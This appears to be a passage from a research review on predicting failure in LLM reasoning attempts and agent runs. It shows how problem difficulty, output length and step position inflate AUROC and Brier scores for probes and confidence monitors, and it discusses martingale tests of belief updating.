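The agent that succeeded in nine of ten runs at one task and one of ten at another had ten successes and ten failures in total. These form 100 pairs of one success and one failure, of which 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 are within a task. A forecast based only on the task gives both runs in each of those 18 pairs the same score, and each tie counts as half. It orders 81 of the 82 pairs between tasks correctly, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90.

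With 500 such tasks instead of two, λ falls to about 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured almost exactly this share in a real set of 500 tasks with ten runs each. With so small a share, a perfect ranking within every task would barely change the pooled AUROC. In David's study, which had one attempt per problem, λ is zero because the pooled AUROC contains no comparisons within a problem.

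### A predictor that never reads the attempt

Bulut used 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems to test how far problem difficulty alone can raise the score. The predictor's forecast for each attempt is the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the forecast was 1 if that attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed.

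This crude predictor had an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the published range of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes on activations. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered 256 times each, so the effect isn't confined to mathematics.

The predictor needs the results of other attempts, which an operator facing a new problem does not have, so it is useful as a baseline but not as a practical monitor. It also shows only that difficulty could produce the published scores. Determining whether difficulty did produce them requires testing an actual probe.

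### The same probe within a problem

For that test, Bulut used David's method on a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. He recovered the activations by running the stored text through a compressed copy of the model. The pooled score uses eight attempts at each problem. The within-problem score uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. Those 22 problems account for 94% of the failures in the collection.

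| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled result matches David's. Within problems, the same probe is indistinguishable from chance, both at that point (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) and at the other nine. Predicting each attempt from the success rate of the same problem's other 255 attempts gives a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

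The pooled score drops sharply within 16 tokens, although the sample stayed the same up to 128. Bulut's explanation is that the first few activations still reflect the prompt, but do so less as the model writes. In David's original experiment, however, AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens. The models differ, and David's solutions were also much shorter, so the model could be well into its solution by 100 tokens. The reconstruction therefore explains the score after four tokens better than it explains David's later scores.

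A probe trained on a mixture of problems might also miss a within-problem signal because problem difficulty is easier to learn. Bulut checked this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average activations before training the probe. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, rose to 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

Separate probes for each problem gave a strong signal on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. In the third, successful and failed attempts were about equally long, so their content must have diverged early.

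### Other comparisons within a question

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same drop. The researchers sampled 32 attempts per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and probed each attempt about 15% of the way through. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Questions | AUROC across questions | AUROC within a question |
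|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the score barely fell, from 0.63 to 0.62.

Information about the attempt does appear later in the run. He and colleagues trained new probes on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, taken at the same relative stage. The within-question AUROC generally rose through the attempt and was between 0.61 and 0.94 in the final stage, just before the conclusion. A monitor could not use these stages directly, because nobody knows how far through a run is until it ends.

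*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the best evidence for an early signal. Kirin gave synthetic logic puzzles to Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same layers four times. Kirin then probed the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

Across 1,164 puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, no better than the 0.681 of a forecast from token probabilities and simple features of the puzzle. But in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe gave the right attempt the higher score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). The puzzle's difficulty can't explain this result, since it was the same for both attempts.

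A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well on these pairs, at 75%, so an operator would not have needed the activations. Kirin then used all 237 available pairs to examine which attempts the probe could separate. When the wrong attempt stated its answer first, the probe ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time. In the remaining 52 pairs, it was right 52% of the time. The probe was mostly detecting early answers, which resemble the answers without reasoning in two of Bulut's problems. Kirin's results on GSM8K (53%) and on a sibling model (57%) were both consistent with chance.

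### The floor under the Brier score

Problem difficulty makes a forecaster's Brier score look too good in the same way. A forecast that states the true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p). So a forecaster who knows the success rate p_c of each problem c, but nothing about the attempt, scores E[p_c(1 − p_c)], averaged over all problems. This is the lowest expected score possible without information about the attempt.

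By the same step as in Murphy's decomposition, the score of a constant forecast at the base rate b exceeds this floor by the variance of the problems' success rates:

b(1 − b) = E[p_c(1 − p_c)] + Var(p_c)

Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. The figures are then the same as for the two tasks, 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. A forecaster who knows only whether each problem is easy or hard gains the 0.16 without reading any of the attempts.

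Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use the same numbers to illustrate a more general rule. Each new layer of information lowers the best achievable score by the average squared change it makes to the forecast. If q is the probability of success given both the problem and the prefix, then

b(1 − b) = Var(p_c) + E[(q − p_c)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is what the problem contributes, the second is what the attempt adds, and the third is the uncertainty that remains. A corresponding decomposition holds for every proper scoring rule, so replacing the Brier score with log loss does not remove the confound.

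Suppose the prefix sorts the attempts at each problem into two equal groups. On the easy problems, one group always succeeds and the other succeeds 80% of the time. On the hard problems, the rates are 20% and 0%. Four perfectly calibrated forecasters have different parts of this information.

| Information used | Brier score | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
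| Attempt only | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Problem only | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Problem and attempt | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

A developer who compared the second and third forecasters by Brier score or pooled AUROC would choose the third, which is useless for deciding between two attempts at the same problem. Forecasting from the attempt as well as the problem improves the Brier score by only 0.01, although it raises the within-problem AUROC from 0.50 to 0.78. In tests on agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that forecasting from a task's past results alone gave a Brier score of 0.103, and adding the current run left it at 0.103.

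The remedy is to compare a monitor with the problem-only floor instead of the base rate. In the example, the fourth forecaster has a skill score of 68% against the base rate but only 11% against the floor of 0.09. The third forecaster has a skill score of 64% against the base rate and 0% against the floor.

This comparison requires several attempts at each problem, and using only a few biases it. If an analyst estimates the success rate p from k attempts, the resulting p(1 − p) averages (k − 1)/k of its true value. Estimates from ten attempts need to be multiplied by 10/9, and those from two attempts need to be doubled.

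### Choosing problems and choosing attempts

For some decisions, knowing only the problem is enough. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt and used the probes' forecasts to send each problem to one of several models. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The probes made their forecasts before any attempt began, so the whole benefit came from information about the problem and the model.

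What matters here is how difficult a problem is for a particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted failures better than ratings based on school students' results, and that the two diverged further as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Such forecasts can also help an operator decide which problems to leave out or pass to a person.

Restarting an attempt at the same problem is a different decision. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, explain why with the same mixture of success rates, 0.9 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are at hard problems, about 450 of those will fail, along with about 50 of the attempts at easy problems. A difficulty-based monitor raises an alarm on all 500 attempts at hard problems. If the operator restarts them, about 50 will succeed, the same number as without the restarts, and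 the tokens from the abandoned attempts are wasted.

The 50 failures on easy problems are the ones worth restarting, because 45 of the new attempts would succeed, but the difficulty-based monitor misses all 50.

An operator could instead stop the attempts at hard problems and use the tokens elsewhere. That can be worthwhile, but it is a decision about which problems to attempt, and a forecast from the prompt would have allowed it before the model began reasoning. If no earlier forecast exists, a probe on the first few tokens is still useful for making that decision.

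### What small models and small samples leave open

Those who think outcomes are visible early can reply that most of the contrary evidence comes from small models and few problems. Bulut's preregistered test is particularly limited because it used only two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and 89 MATH problems. The baseline forecast used each problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features, along with which model was answering. Bulut tested whether adding fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as average next-token uncertainty and changes in the activations, would improve that forecast.

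Adding the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 on 33 attempts at held-out problems. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the early signals could be worthless or moderately useful. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 test attempts perfectly, so there was no room for improvement. For Ministral, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but on only 17 attempts. The early signals lowered the AUROC for predicting a second outcome, whether fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens usually solved the problem, but the interval for that change also included zero.

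The comparison within 22 problems has a much narrower interval. At four tokens, the interval rules out an average AUROC above 0.527, or above 0.562 if problems are weighted by their number of pairs. But the comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, one subject and a linear probe, and it stops at 512 tokens, though attempts could run to 32,000. Bulut expects within-problem tests to shrink the published results for probes on intermediate answers too, but has not tested this.

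A separate experiment suggests that prefixes start to matter later. Bulut compared continuing from a model's own prefix with restarting on the same total number of tokens. In only one of 178 combinations of problem and model did a prefix give a large advantage that fresh attempts could not match. Among long prefixes by Ministral, however, continuing beat restarting in all nine exact comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. These were prefixes from which most continuations succeeded, so some advantage was to be expected. With a larger budget, fresh attempts usually did as well, which suggests that the prefix mainly saved tokens.

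Sampling more continuations would not remove all the uncertainty, because the model can succeed or fail from the same point. Bulut took 148 cases in which one, two or three of four continuations had succeeded, and raised the number of continuations to eight. In 55 of those cases, between three and five of the eight succeeded. The outcome at such a point is still open, so even an ideal monitor would give a forecast near 0.5.

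## How much of the signal is length and position

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but those attempts can still differ in length. Wrong attempts tend to run longer than right ones, so any score that drifts up or down as the text grows will predict failure to some extent. A monitor is worth building only if it predicts failure better than token count does, since counting tokens takes almost no compute.

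### Why wrong attempts run longer

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 attempts per question from four reasoning models. They excluded attempts that ran out of tokens, compared the accuracy of the shortest, a random and the longest attempt at each question, and averaged the results over three mathematics competitions.

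| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Part of the extra text comes from changes of direction. Wrong attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B contained an average of 352 words such as "wait" and "alternatively", while correct ones contained 95.

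Length also reflects difficulty, because harder questions take more tokens. On the easiest third of the competition questions, the same model's right attempts averaged 4,900 tokens and its wrong attempts 13,700. On the hardest third, the averages were 14,400 and 15,800, so the gap shrank from 8,800 tokens to 1,400. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, wrong attempts were no longer than right ones for any of the four models.

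Token limits add to the effect because an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer counts as a failure. In an experiment by Mallappa on MATH-500, 21.4% of attempts failed, and more than four-fifths of those failures (17.7% of all attempts) hit the limit.

Training may also contribute. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, divides the training signal for each response by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this division. With it, wrong answers on TriviaQA averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795. Without it, the averages were 1,314 and 1,003. The division therefore explains some, but not all, of the gap in average length.

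### Length as a confidence score

In their main experiments, Devic and colleagues use length as a confidence score, with shorter attempts scoring higher. For reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, the average AUROC of length across ten datasets was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of the average for stated confidence. Adding the two scores, after putting them on the same scale, gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons, so they do not carry exactly the same information.

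Across eight models, Althoubi found even higher AUROCs for length on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, they ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. These comparisons mix problems of different difficulty, which raises the AUROC of length. Althoubi's highest AUROC on MATH-500 came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, whereas Devic and colleagues had concluded that length becomes informative only after such training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the questions Devic and colleagues used, most of which have answers that vary little in length.

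Scores that seem to measure something else can also reflect length. For example, a longer text has room for more hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Counting hedges in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807, but when Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

### An audit of token confidence

DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, scores an attempt by its lowest average token confidence over a 2,048-token window. This score may also partly reflect length or position. In October 2026, Mallappa tested it on 16 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The AUROCs compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem and include only attempts that reached an answer, so neither difficulty nor the token limit can inflate them.

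| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Fast fluctuations in confidence, length removed | 0.554 | 0.549 |

Length clearly beat DeepConf on MATH-500 and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the DeepConf score and the logarithm of length, then fitted a straight line predicting the score from log length. The remaining AUROC measures how well distance above or below that line ranks the attempts. An attempt whose low score is fully explained by its length falls on the line, so the adjusted score does not flag it.

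The DeepConf score was at chance on both sets after this adjustment. The 95% interval is fairly narrow for GSM8K (0.463 to 0.575) but wide for MATH-500 (0.372 to 0.607), where only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers. The MATH-500 result therefore does not rule out a modest signal.

Confidence also varied slightly more rapidly from token to token in wrong attempts. Length did not fully explain this difference, but ranking attempts by both this variation and length worked no better than ranking them by length alone.

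### Why the lowest average falls

A longer attempt has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Suppose the window average varies around a constant level. An attempt of 2,048 tokens has only one window, whose expected value is that level. An attempt of 6,144 tokens has room for three separate windows. If their averages are independent and normally distributed, the lowest will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations below the level. The longer attempt therefore tends to get a worse score, even though the model was equally confident throughout.

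The size of this effect depends on how much the window averages vary. Mallappa found that confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low over long stretches of text. Averaging does not cancel these drifts, so the lowest average keeps falling as the text gets longer. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', averaging 2,048 tokens would divide the standard deviation by about 45, and the lowest average would hardly change with length.

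Mallappa checked this within single attempts of at least 6,144 tokens. Between the first 2,048 tokens and the first 6,144, the DeepConf score fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which destroys their slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Keeping the mixture of slow and fast variation but randomising its timing increased the fall to 1.10 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on GSM8K.

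Slow drift is therefore enough to produce the fall, even without the local breakdowns in reasoning that Fu and colleagues had in mind. The drift also gives a monitor with a fixed threshold more opportunities to stop a long attempt, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

This explanation fits MATH-500 better than GSM8K. Three-quarters of the answered GSM8K attempts were shorter than one window, so their DeepConf score was their average confidence, which fell with length.

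### Stopping early or sampling less

Mallappa also simulated early stopping. For each problem, four complete attempts set the normal level of confidence, and a detector monitored the other twelve. Attempts that the detector stopped did not count in the vote on the final answer. One type of detector applied a threshold to a moving average of confidence, as DeepConf does. Another, CUSUM, adds up shortfalls in confidence and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

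On MATH-500, the simplest alternative, sampling fewer attempts, did best at every token budget. With half the tokens it reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best detector. With 70% of the tokens it reached 90.8%, compared with 89.4% for CUSUM and 88.7% for the 2,048-token average. These gaps are only three or four problems out of 200. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other when using 40% to 70% of the tokens.

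Stopping every attempt at a fixed number of tokens was much worse, because it cut off long attempts that would have been right. Length can therefore be a poor basis for stopping attempts that are still running, even when it ranks finished attempts well.

Mallappa also tried dropping low-scoring attempts from the vote, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. On MATH-500, though, even perfect selection could have solved only one more problem, because the full vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 92.5%.

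The experiments by Fu and colleagues left more room for improvement. With DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, keeping only the tenth of attempts with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens raised the vote's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%. That score is an average over a fixed number of tokens, not a minimum over windows, so having more windows does not in itself lower it. It could still be related to length in other ways. Hassid and colleagues found that shorter attempts were more accurate in much larger models too, so choosing the shortest tenth would be a natural comparison.

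### Position in an agent's run

An agent can give a forecast at every step, and evaluations often score all those steps together, which makes the step number look like a good forecaster. Suppose successful runs end after 10 steps, failed runs continue to a limit of 30, and each step's score is the negative of its step number. A random step from a failed run has a two-thirds chance of coming after step 10, where it scores lower than every step of a successful run. Otherwise, it is equally likely to score higher or lower than a random step from a successful run. The AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83, although all runs still in progress at a given step have the same score.

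Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to forecast success and measured how much of the result came from position. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. It worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). Unlike the rewards of Damani and colleagues, which score confidence in a single finished answer, Hathidara's method scores every step against the outcome of the whole episode:

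1. The agent attempts a task six times. At each step it writes an action and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the episode will eventually succeed.
2. When an episode ends, all its steps receive the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. A step with confidence c (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) earns 1 − (c − Y)², the Brier score turned into a reward. Smaller terms reward the correct format and discourage the confidence values from collapsing.
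4. Training reinforces steps that earn more than the average for that task, and also rewards the success of the attempt itself.

Hathidara reports four versions of the AUROC, which differ in the steps they compare.

| AUROC | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Difficulty, position, the attempt |
| Between-task | As above, with each confidence replaced by its task's average | Difficulty |
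| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position, the attempt |
| Depth-matched within-task | Steps with the same number in attempts at the same task | The attempt |

### Training on recorded episodes

In the offline experiments, the agent learned from recordings of its untrained version. Each task had only one episode, so only the pooled AUROC was available. Hathidara compared the agent's confidence with a regression that used only step number and output length, and also removed the effects of both from the confidence scores.

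| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Confidence before training, step and length removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Confidence after training, step and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training, step and length removed | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

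After training, steps in the top tenth by confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful episode. But the regression did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Training still added some signal beyond position and length, since the adjusted AUROC rose well above chance in all three. Some of that signal may be task difficulty, which cannot be separated using these recordings. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

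The last row weakens the case for training the model's stated confidence. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Without any training, it did better than the trained confidence on ALFWorld and equally well on WebShop after the same adjustment. TextWorld is the only benchmark where training would have clearly helped an operator with access to token probabilities.

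The form of the reward mattered little. On WebShop, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. One of the rewards used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule.

### Training on live episodes

In the online experiments, the agent acted and learned from its own attempts. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent on ALFWorld with variations of the Brier reward and tested them on 128 new tasks.

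| Measure | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| AUROC of step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.827–0.845 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
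| Depth-matched AUROC, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 mostly reflects the base rate. About 20% of the episodes succeeded, but failed episodes lasted so much longer that only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful ones. A constant forecast at that step-level rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, and training lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.16.

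One version remained overconfident partly because its reward included an extra term, 0.4c(1 − c), which is largest when confidence c is 0.5. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest at c = (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of c = p. For p = 0.05, this gives c = 0.18, close to the version's average confidence of 0.16.

The first three steps give better evidence that the forecast is useful, because step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50 there. The pooled AUROC rose for all four versions. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. This would help an operator choose which tasks to leave to the agent.

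It would help much less in choosing between attempts at the same task, because the within-task AUROC did not improve reliably for any version. Where Hathidara could compare the same tasks before and after training, the estimated changes were all slightly negative, and the intervals ruled out gains above about 0.06. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks. The depth-matched AUROC of 0.633 suggests that the untrained agent already had some information about its attempts, but training did not measurably add to it.

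On TextWorld, the trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps averaged 0.506, no better than chance, and an agent trained without the confidence reward reached 0.517. The trained agent's score had risen by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a comparison, which Hathidara describes as an emerging ability to judge attempts. The gain seems to have brought a score that was slightly below chance up to chance.

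### Controls for length and position

Devic and colleagues, Althoubi, and Mallappa all recommend reporting length alone as a baseline for any new confidence score. Althoubi and Mallappa also recommend checking how much signal remains once length is removed. For agents, Hathidara's results suggest comparing attempts at the same task and at the same step. A method for stopping attempts should also be compared with sampling fewer attempts.

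Adjusting for length can remove useful evidence. If a model makes a mistake and then writes thousands of tokens trying to repair it, the length is a sign of trouble. A score that no longer predicts failure after the adjustment may still do so without it, but an operator could get the same prediction by counting tokens. A linear adjustment can also leave some of the length effect behind if the true relationship is curved.

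*U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate length from the content of the reasoning more cleanly. A model first answers a question without reasoning. The researchers then insert longer and longer sequences of irrelevant counting before the same answer and recompute the confidence score. Since the answer does not change, any systematic change in the score must come from the inserted text.

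Some confidence scores pass such checks. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship across models between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence.

Length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 from MATH-500 to other benchmarks. For all eight models, this drop was the largest or nearly the largest of any signal. A length threshold that works on one kind of task may therefore fail on another.

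Mallappa's audit covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one sampling temperature and two sets of mathematics problems. That is enough to show that a published confidence score can seem useful because of length, and slow drift would affect a minimum in any model whose confidence drifts in the same way. The audit cannot show how strong the effect is in the models Fu and colleagues used, which have up to 120 billion parameters and make longer attempts at harder problems.

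Hathidara's online results are similarly limited because each version of the reward had one training run. A 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the gain included zero. Only six or seven of its test tasks had both successes and failures, which is too few to tell whether a larger agent can judge its own attempts better.

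## Whether the warning comes in time

A forecast that reflects how an attempt is going, and not just its difficulty or length, can still come too late to act on. To judge a monitor, an operator also needs to know how early its forecasts begin to distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

### How an ideal forecast moves

An ideal online forecast b_t is the true probability of success given the prefix. Suppose it is 0.6, and the next passage can go in two equally likely directions, one leading to a probability of 0.8 and the other to 0.4. The average of the two is 0.6, the present forecast. The same holds at every prefix, because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next passage, weighted by how likely each passage is:

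E[b_{t+1} | prefix up to t] = b_t

The forecast may change, but its expected change is zero, which is called the martingale property. A forecaster who expects the number to rise should already have raised it. A forecast of 0.9 can still rise slightly most of the time, if its occasional falls are large enough to balance the rises.

The property also determines how the Brier score should improve. A forecast equal to the true probability has an expected score of b_t(1 − b_t), which is 0.24 in the example. After the next passage it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, an average of 0.20. The fall of 0.04 equals the square of the 0.2 change in the forecast. In general, because the expected change is zero,

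E[b_{t+1}(1 − b_{t+1})] = b_t(1 − b_t) − E[(b_{t+1} − b_t)²]

The expected Brier score therefore falls at each step by the expected squared change in the forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado gave this rule for layers of information, and here each new passage of text is a layer.

When the outcome is known, the forecast is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains. If the forecasts were updated correctly, their squared changes over the whole attempt add up, on average, to the initial uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a forecast that starts at 0.6. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) credits Augenblick and Rabin with a test based on this equality. If forecasts move more, on average, than their uncertainty falls, they did not come from correct updating, whatever process produced the evidence.

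A similar argument limits how often a monitor should raise an alarm. Suppose 2% of runs fail and an ideal monitor raises an alarm when its forecast probability of failure reaches 50%. At least half of the runs with an alarm must go on to fail, and only 2% of all runs fail, so at most 4% of runs can have an alarm.

The martingale property applies to all attempts together, not separately to successes and failures. Of the attempts at 0.6 that eventually succeed, two-thirds pass through 0.8 and the rest through 0.4, so their average forecast rises to 0.67. The average for the eventual failures falls to 0.5. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average true probability never falls along attempts that end correctly. So when a chart shows the average forecasts for successes and failures drifting apart, it does not show that anyone could have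 predicted the drift.

### The same average with different timing

Two forecasters can both behave in this ideal way and have the same average Brier score even when their information arrives at different times. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

| Part of the run | Early forecaster | Brier score | Late forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 64% | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
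| Last 36% | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.16 | | 0.16 |

Both forecasters are calibrated at every point. Of the attempts that the early forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of success, 80% succeed, and the late forecaster is always right once it is certain.

The average gives some credit for early information, but it trades off earliness against accuracy at a fixed rate. The early forecaster improves on the constant forecast by 0.09 throughout the run. The late one improves on it by 0.25 for 36% of the run, which also averages 0.09. The average alone therefore cannot distinguish weak information at the start from complete information near the end.

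Suppose an operator has 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Stopping every attempt that the early forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of success saves 500,000 tokens and ends 40 of the 50 failures, but it also ends ten attempts that would have succeeded. Waiting for the late forecaster saves only 180,000 tokens but ends no attempts that would have succeeded. The better choice depends on how much a success is worth. But if the attempts belong to an agent that sends an irreversible payment halfway through, the late forecaster cannot prevent any of the bad payments. A plot of the Brier score at each point in the run would show this difference between the forecasters, which the average score hides.

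### Predictable changes of belief

The martingale property also provides a way to test forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models considered whether future events would happen, whether a conference would accept a paper given its abstract and reviews, and whether opinions from a Reddit debating forum were right. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

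change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero on average when a model updates correctly. With a score of 0.1, a belief at 0.8 tends to change by 0.04 more than a belief at 0.4. He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment" because the model tends to move further in the direction it already favours.

Each model reasoned alone under three prompts: one with no special instruction, one that encouraged critical thinking, and one that told the model to keep to its initial view. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These are changes per reasoning step, so they can add up over a long chain. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, had a positive score in all nine of its combinations, from 0.012 to 0.069. When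 two copies of a model debated future events, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

A predictable change can also be an improvement. A model that starts too cautiously at 0.6 and reasons its way to a well-founded 0.8 also has a positive Martingale Score. But on the forecasting questions, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which counts against this more favorable reading. When the Martingale Score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, and when it was 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25. He et al. found no such link for paper reviews. The three negative Martingale Scores are also puzzling, because they all came from paper reviews under the prompt to keep to the initial view, which should have strengthened entrenchment.

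### Noise in the reading of beliefs

Errors by the judge model distort the score. If the judge happens to rate one belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have changed its mind. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that the slope for a perfect updater then tends towards

−σ² ÷ (V + σ²)

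where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² the variance of the judge's errors. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is −0.059. That is larger in size than the average He and colleagues found for future events. The errors also add 2σ² to the apparent squared movement at every step, so a perfect updater seems to overreact on both tests.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the belief from one step earlier, because the error in that reading doesn't affect the measured change. For a simulated perfect updater with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they are, noise lowered He and colleagues' scores, and the real entrenchment was stronger than they reported.

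Akke and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results of each round before the next. The models overreacted to new results, even after the correction. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues' models were mostly reasoning about information they already had, as a model does when it attempts a mathematics problem, whereas Akke and colleagues' models kept receiving data, as an agent does when it runs tests or searches the web.

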